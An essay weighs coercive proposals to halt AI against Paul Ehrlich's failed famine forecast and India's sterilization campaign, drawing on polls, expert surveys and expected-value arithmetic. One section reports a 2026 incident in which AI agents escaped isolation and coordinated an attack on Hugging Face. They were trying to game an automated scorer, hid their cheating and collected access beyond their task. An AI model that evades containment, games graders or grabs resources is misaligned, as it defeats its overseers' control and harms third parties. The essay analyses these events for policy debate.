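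The legal scholar Alan Greene makes a more limited defense in *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), arguing that European governments should formally declare an emergency before imposing pandemic lockdowns. The convention lets states suspend some rights for as long as a crisis lasts. An open declaration keeps unusual powers separate from ordinary law. A government that uses them without admitting it may come to treat them as normal.

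Greene's approach would suit a brief shutdown of runaway AI, but it fits MIRI's halt poorly because the halt, unlike a pandemic, might last for decades. People born under such long restrictions would know them only as ordinary law, so these restrictions need the kind of approval that ordinary laws receive, including regular votes on whether to keep them.

Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp had been unfair to Bostrom because he had left open whether his hypothesis was true. Others replied that aspiring autocrats would ignore his caveats. Both points are reasonable. The dispute matters less for the other proposals, since Yudkowsky and MIRI plainly want governments to act.

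Cremer and Kemp are open to halting technology, and complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. They would probably find an AI treaty easier to accept than Bostrom's Panopticon, provided the treaty was democratic. They want citizens' assemblies to debate policies meant to reduce the risk, and a wider group of ordinary people to then approve them.

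They trust democracy partly because of evidence that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and partly because theoretical work suggests that diverse groups make better decisions. But India's voters ended the sterilization campaign only after millions of operations. Frightened citizens might also approve harsh measures, especially if other people would bear them, and an assembly in Ohio cannot consent for someone in Lagos. Asking ordinary people would still be better than most of the AI proposals, which leave the decision to governments or companies.

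### What the public has been willing to support

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted in late September and published in October. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that slightly less than half thought competing with China should be a high priority, which is President Trump's concern in opposing a slowdown.

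Those answers don't show support for force. A person can believe that AI is moving too fast and want safety tests, better protection for workers or more caution from companies. The poll's published summary covers the pace of AI, the government's priorities and trust in politicians, but not prison terms, sabotage or airstrikes. Many respondents also distrust the politicians who would use such powers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

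Other polls find support for rules, and for some kinds of international control:

- Gallup found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.
- About 60 percent supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*
- In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74 percent favored a treaty against AI weapons that attack without a human decision. A UN agency would check compliance and enforce the ban.

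Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the closest parallel to support for an enforced ban on superintelligence. But autonomous weapons are made to kill, while superintelligence might also cure diseases. A UN agency with monitoring powers is also very different from a coalition that bombs countries for being outside a treaty.

Support can fall when pollsters mention compulsion. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply with the government, and 35 percent supported it. The question came from a dispute over the military's access to Anthropic's technology, so the government would have been forcing a company to loosen its limits. People might feel differently about a law that forced a company to be more careful.

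*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults, 78 percent of whom rated the monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI at six or more out of ten in importance. The researchers also asked whom people would trust to "manage and operate" advanced AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of management, more than half preferred a multinational or public-private partnership, even though most respondents also wanted the United States to lead in AI. The question assumes that somebody will be running advanced AI, and the researchers deliberately did not address what powers the overseers would have.

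Planners in India once mistook stated approval for consent. In a 1950s study of villages in Punjab, many people told Harvard researchers that they favored contraception. They accepted the tablets they were offered but never took them. The scholar Mahmood Mamdani later found that some had agreed out of politeness and still wanted large families. Polls about AI may have a similar weakness, because people can tell an interviewer that development should slow down without having to give anything up.

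Votes on data centers are better evidence of what people will accept, since many had legal effects. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts the results from November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Nine of these 40 votes were nonbinding. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

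Most of the campaigning was about local effects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes a Florida organizer who heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door he knocked on. Black environmental groups had fought for years over pollution and who decides where such facilities go. Someone who uses AI every day could vote to ban data centers because of an electricity bill, and the company could then build in the next county.

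The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also suggests that the ballots were not mainly about extinction. Opposition to a local data center rose 12 points after March 2026, while opinions on regulating AI and expectations of its effects barely changed. If fear of superintelligence had driven the opposition, support for regulation would probably have risen too.

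The ballots show that voters will impose binding limits on the AI industry when they can see the costs and decide for themselves. Residents of a town that bans data centers give up the jobs and tax revenue, and they can repeal the ban at a later election. They did not vote on limits for people in other countries, who had no vote themselves.

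## How good the evidence behind the forecasts is

If the danger is not real, a coercive measure does harm with no benefit, even when a legislature has approved it and courts can review it. The forecasts about population and AI each start with a measurable, well-documented trend, the growth of the population or of AI's abilities, and predict where it will lead. Most of the doubt is therefore about the predictions.

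### Why the famine forecast failed

Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people. He cited a doubling time of 37 years, which would have meant 7 billion people in 2005. The population reached 7 billion in 2011.

Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine assumed that farmers could not raise their harvests as fast as the population grew, but they raised them faster. Agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled, according to Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). According to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't*, growing a given amount of crops takes nearly 70 percent less land than it did 55 years ago, so each acre yields more than three times as much.

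Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* gives the Green Revolution most of the credit for averting the mass famine Ehrlich forecast. Governments and research institutes supplied poor countries with high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, so the forecast already looked doubtful two years after Ehrlich published it.

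Falling fertility made little difference that soon, because a few years of smaller families barely change the number of people alive. It mattered more in the long run. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have about 2.2 today, close to the rate at which a population replaces itself. Compulsion probably contributed to the fall in China, but fertility also fell in many countries without it. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, points out that Singapore, South Korea, Japan and China now worry about shrinking workforces and want more births.

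Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong. In 2009 he said that the most serious flaw in his book might be that it was "much too optimistic", and The New York Times called his predictions "premature" in its obituary. Premature predictions should come closer to being true over time, but these have moved further away. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, although the population had more than doubled. The comparison somewhat overstates what modern farming achieved, since most of the deaths in the 1960s came from a famine in China that Mao's policies had caused.

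Ehrlich had evidence against his forecast when he wrote it, and gave it too little weight. The new crops were already known, and The Conversation's *A long fuse* describes optimists pointing to the large yield increases farmers had already achieved by the late 1960s. Many experts still shared his fears, and even Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the Green Revolution, agreed with him about the danger of population growth.

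### The theoretical case for AI extinction

There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk, so the forecast of human extinction from AI rests first on a chain of reasoning. Its conclusion depends on the three questions that Kraus considers unsettled, about alignment, takeover and how people would react beforehand.

Small disagreements about these questions produce large disagreements about the result. Someone who gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 97 percent chance, assuming the earlier pessimistic answers are right, will put the chance of extinction at about 91 percent (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance will put it at 12.5 percent. These figures are close to the estimates of MIRI's leaders and many other experts, respectively, and no experiment has shown which set of answers is better.

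Where direct evidence is missing, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on analogies. They compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, all of which can fail in ways that engineers discover too late. Kraus replies that other comparisons support the opposite conclusion. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas advanced AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chatbots.

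The most important untested assumption is that there will be a sharp break between AI that people can safely study and AI that can kill everyone. Methods that worked on every earlier model could then fail on the first model that can kill everyone, whereas a gradual change would let engineers improve their methods a little with each generation. Kraus finds no convincing reason in the book to expect a sharp break, but he has no proof that it won't happen.

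### What experts estimate

In 2023 a team led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. The median answer to the main question was 5 percent.

Concern has not faded since. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by Grace and colleagues. Over half put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so the survey is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products.

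Surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence of how large the danger is. The survey questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could include futures in which people lose control but survive. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date for even odds was 2116.

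People who are good at building AI may be no better than others at predicting its effects on the world. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI specialists together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the specialists and about 0.4 percent among the superforecasters, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. But the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They expected it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and it did so in 2025.

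In 2026 individual insiders drew more attention than surveys. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". Ball objects less to the number than to the assumption that the people who make AI must know best what it will do. The objection is reasonable, though it applies equally to insiders who say AI is safe.

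### What AI systems have done

The newest evidence comes from watching AI systems themselves. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test that included some impossible tasks escaped from OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted with the safety group Redwood Research.

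OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer graded their tasks so they could trick it. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

The incident supports parts of the argument that AI poses an extinction risk. Besides pursuing an unintended goal, the agents kept working around obstacles, as MIRI had predicted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some stopped their own tasks and began collecting information and access that might help the group. This is consistent with MIRI's claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

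This is much weaker evidence about whether AI would want people dead or could defeat them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though many tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. They also got in each other's way, and the whole effort did not raise their scores. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and stopped the tests once it understood what was happening.

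The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read much of the material, although METR says these agents are often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, but METR said it had noted any omissions that were important to the report's conclusions.

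OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan, who rejects the forecasts of doom even after the rogue-agent incidents.

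Such an incident should change people's minds less if it would also be likely in a world where AI is manageable. To use invented figures, a person might give extinction a 10 percent chance. She might think an incident like this was 90 percent likely if AI is going to kill everyone and 60 percent likely if people will learn to control it, because clumsy cheating is an ordinary problem with immature technology. Her estimate should then rise to about 14 percent (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54)), which is a real change but not enough to make a skeptic support airstrikes.

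### Multiplying a small risk by eight billion lives

Many people who favor drastic measures accept that the evidence is uncertain, and reply that the stakes are high enough to act anyway. Kraus himself writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The reasoning behind this is a rule from decision theory. A government should act if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* is the cost of the measure.

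Extinction would kill 8 billion people. If its probability is 10 percent, a measure that halves the risk saves an expected 400 million lives (0.1 × 0.5 × 8 billion). If the probability is 0.1 percent, the measure still saves an expected 4 million lives.

The rule therefore barely responds to evidence. A measure that would kill a million people passes the test whenever the risk of extinction is above 1 in 4,000 (1 million ÷ 4 billion). If the estimated risk fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the rule would still recommend the measure. No survey or theoretical argument is precise enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 400 from one of 1 in 4,000. If future generations count as well, and a trillion possible lives are at stake, the threshold falls to 1 in 500,000.

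Ehrlich's version of Pascal's wager worked similarly, and the rule would have supported what he wanted. In the most optimistic of his three scenarios, as many as half a billion people starve. If an official in 1968 had given that scenario a 10 percent chance and believed that compulsory sterilization around the world would halve it, the policy would have saved an expected 25 million lives. With a 1 percent chance, it would have saved 2.5 million. Forced vasectomies kill few people, so a calculation that counted only lives would have favored them in either case.

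Scott Alexander briefly discusses this problem in an Astral Codex Ten post about bad arguments against AI safety. He writes that some people multiply even a 1 percent chance of disaster by its size and end up very concerned. When the chance is small enough, this becomes the kind of reasoning used in Pascal's wager, and "nobody has a good theory of where the tails begin". A 10 percent risk is clearly worth acting on and a one-in-a-trillion risk is not, but multiplying a risk's chance by its size doesn't show where the line between them falls.

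### Counting the measure's own risks

The calculation looks one-sided partly because it treats the harm from acting as small and certain. A drastic measure can also cause a war or a tyranny, or delay discoveries that would have saved lives. Pessimists Archive objects that even a six-month pause would kill people by delaying new drugs. These harms should be counted in *C*, and they can be very large.

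Here is one way to include them, again with invented figures:

- a 1 percent chance that the measure starts a war that kills 1 billion people, or 10 million expected deaths
- a 1 percent chance that it leads to a permanent global tyranny, counted as half as bad as extinction, or the equivalent of 40 million deaths
- a ten-year delay to treatments that would have saved 200,000 people a year, or 2 million deaths

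The total is 52 million. Only the additional risk should count, because an unchecked race to build superintelligence could also end in war or tyranny.

| Chance of extinction without the measure | Expected lives saved by halving it | Balance after subtracting 52 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | +348 million |
| 5% | 200 million | +148 million |
| 1.3% | 52 million | 0 |
| 0.4% | 16 million | −36 million |
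| 0.1% | 4 million | −48 million |

The measure does more good than harm only if the risk is above 1.3 percent. The median answer from the 2023 survey is above that threshold and the superforecasters' estimate is below it, so support for the measure depends on which forecast a person trusts.

But the conclusion also depends on guesses about politics that are no firmer than the guesses about AI. If the chance of a permanent tyranny is 10 percent instead of 1, the total expected harm rises to 412 million, and even a person who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent should reject the measure. If the chance of tyranny is 1 percent, the same person should still reject the measure if it removes only 5 percent of the extinction risk instead of half, because it would then save an expected 40 million lives. Supporters of coercion often argue at length about the size of the danger and say much less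 about how far their remedy would reduce it. In India's case, both the forecast and the remedy were doubtful.

Modest measures are easier to justify by this arithmetic. Suppose a shutdown power removed only 1 percent of the risk and did harm equivalent to the loss of 10,000 lives. At a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, it would save an expected 80,000 lives, so even a fairly confident skeptic could support it.

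### The comparison with Ehrlich in print

Pessimists Archive published a comparison of Yudkowsky and Ehrlich the week Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared. It argues that both men were fatalists who claimed to be scientific and would never admit a mistake. It also warns that governments acted on Ehrlich's ideas, which led to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and it sees "grim echoes" in Yudkowsky's call to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike.

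Ronald Bailey, a science writer, made a related argument that year in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. He lists Ehrlich's predictions with others that he considers failures. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds against humanity surviving the century at about three to one, and in 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution predicted that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct by 2000. Bailey concludes that people are terrible at foresight and should learn about AI by trial and error.

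Parts of both articles look weaker now than when they were published. Pessimists Archive doubted that anyone was close to building a superintelligence. Bailey stressed that GPT-4 could reason only when a person prompted it, but three years later OpenAI's agents organized an attack that no person had requested. His case for trial and error has the same flaw as LeCun's comparison with airliners, since people might not survive the errors.

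Pessimists Archive's best question is how long the world must go on before Yudkowsky admits he was wrong. Ehrlich gave a date for his forecast, and the 1970s passed without it coming true. Yudkowsky's forecast applies only once somebody builds a superintelligence. Until then, the passage of time can't refute it, so a government that acted on it might never learn that it had made a mistake. Other forecasts are easier to check. In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, although the paper presents its story as one possible future.

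The newest version of the comparison is *The Doom Franchise* (2026), in which the computer scientist Ben Recht places forecasts of AI doom in a tradition with Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*. In his view, charts of exponential growth make a story about the future look objective and shut out people without technical training, even though the resulting policies affect them too. Song Jian's calculations in China fit this description very well.

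Yet Recht also calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", since companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what the scenarios describe. Nobody in 1968 was trying to cause a famine, which weakens the analogy. If powerful organizations are working toward a dangerous outcome, a prediction that they will reach it deserves more attention than an extrapolated curve, though they might still fail or succeed safely.

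### Whether Ehrlich was wrong to act on his forecast

In Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, Alexander writes a dialogue about eugenics and population control in which a character called Coria claims that "in expectation, Paul Ehrlich did nothing wrong", meaning that he should be judged by what he could reasonably foresee rather than by what happened later. Coria says that Ehrlich extrapolated from the trends of his time, that few forecasters thought anything like the Green Revolution possible, and that sterilization would have been the only way to save the world if Ehrlich had been right.

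Coria doesn't think individuals may break moral rules whenever they expect good results. She says Ehrlich took his case to governments, and governments may do things in the public interest that would be crimes for a private person, such as seizing property or confining people during an epidemic. She would judge governments by their results, so she considers India's campaign bad, but she sees Ehrlich's part as an honest mistake. Coria cheerfully agrees when another character objects that this could justify anything.

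Her defense is weaker on the facts than it sounds. Yields were rising before Ehrlich's book appeared, so he could have foreseen more than she allows. India's officials had even less excuse, because by 1976, at the height of the sterilization campaign, the country's wheat harvest was close to 29 million tons, more than double the 1965 harvest. Anyone who proposes to operate on millions of people by force has a moral as well as an intellectual duty to look hard for evidence that they are mistaken.

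Coria does not speak for Alexander. In his own voice, he endorses a passage by another character, Beroe, who argues that past atrocities should rarely make people ban speech, belief or opinion, because a society that bans them loses its ability to correct itself. He says he "definitely" does not agree with Coria's final paragraph, which treats Ehrlich and his opponents as equally good people who differ only in intelligence. But he admits the problem bothers him, because he struggles to find a middle ground between Coria's position and the view that governments should do almost nothing.

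Courts require stronger evidence when the consequences are more severe. A person can lose a lawsuit over money if the claim against her is more likely true than not, but the state can imprison her only if a prosecutor proves a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If governments applied the same principle to forecasts, moderate evidence could justify an inspection or a testing rule, but bombing or sterilizing people would require something close to proof. Supporters of a halt would answer that extinction can't be proven until it is too late to prevent it.

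### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long treated fears of overpopulation and AI as related. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he lists overpopulation and newer worries about robots as visions of doomsday. On September 20, 2026, after a quarrel on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate. He called such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever insults, and thought bets on verifiable predictions would be more useful. He also repeated that most extinction scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

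One of Pinker's main objections is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He argues that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which take time however fast it thinks.

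Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needed only to claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level. Abilities also tend to rise together, in animals as well as in AI. For example, the models that translate best also write better sonnets and predict political events more accurately. Alexander recalled that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. GPT-3 could not reliably add two trophies and one trophy, but an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

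Alexander is right that AI's abilities are growing, and Pinker's doubts about that trend have held up poorly. But Ehrlich was also right about a trend, and his forecasts still failed. We cannot determine from the growth of AI's abilities alone whether a superintelligence would have hostile goals, or how much its need for experiments would slow it down.

Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker dismissing such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

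The phrase is fair in that nobody calculated the figures from past cases, and a decision rule that multiplies a guess by 8 billion people gives a result that looks more precise than it is. But even without giving a number, a government that lets development continue is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, and it should be able to explain why.

Robbins and Alexander are also closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want regulation, and that neither wants a ban, though Alexander would welcome a pause that included governments. A person can therefore believe that the chance of extinction is one in four without supporting the harshest proposals.

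### What one failed forecast can prove

In his post about bad arguments, Alexander argues against the claim that AI must be safe because earlier fears, such as overpopulation, proved wrong. He compares it to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI must be a fish. One failed forecast shows only what everybody already knew, that forecasts of disaster can fail.

Bailey's list of failures would be stronger evidence if he had chosen the cases fairly, but he was looking for false alarms. Someone looking for neglected warnings could list tobacco, leaded gasoline and the tensions that led to the First World War. A researcher would have to count both kinds to show that false alarms are more common, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so or could. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed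 the idea of nuclear power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

The track record of extinction forecasts also can't show how large the danger was. Every such forecast so far has been wrong or is still pending, but nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Predictions of lesser disasters are easier to learn from, and some were partly right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how British politicians between the world wars expected bombers to destroy civilization. Civilization survived, but bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. The article argues that such fears, from bombers to overpopulation to AI, follow a common pattern, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own assessment.

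Ehrlich's failure is more useful as a guide to where a forecast can go wrong. He measured one trend carefully but assumed that people would not adapt to it. A critic of the AI forecast should ask whether it rests on the same assumption about engineers, companies and governments. Kraus thinks it partly does, because Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world that hardly reacts to AI before the takeover. OpenAI reacted to the Hugging Face attack by isolating the model most responsible, delaying some of its training and tightening its security.

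Adaptation worked against famine because the danger came in stages. A bad harvest in one region raised prices and alarmed officials elsewhere, and plant breeders could try again the next season. AI has so far produced similar warnings, and people could bear the harm involved. If that continues, the forecast of extinction may fail much as Ehrlich's did. MIRI argues that the warnings will stop being survivable at some level of AI ability that nobody can identify in advance. Neither the history of population nor the incidents of 2026 can show whether that is true.
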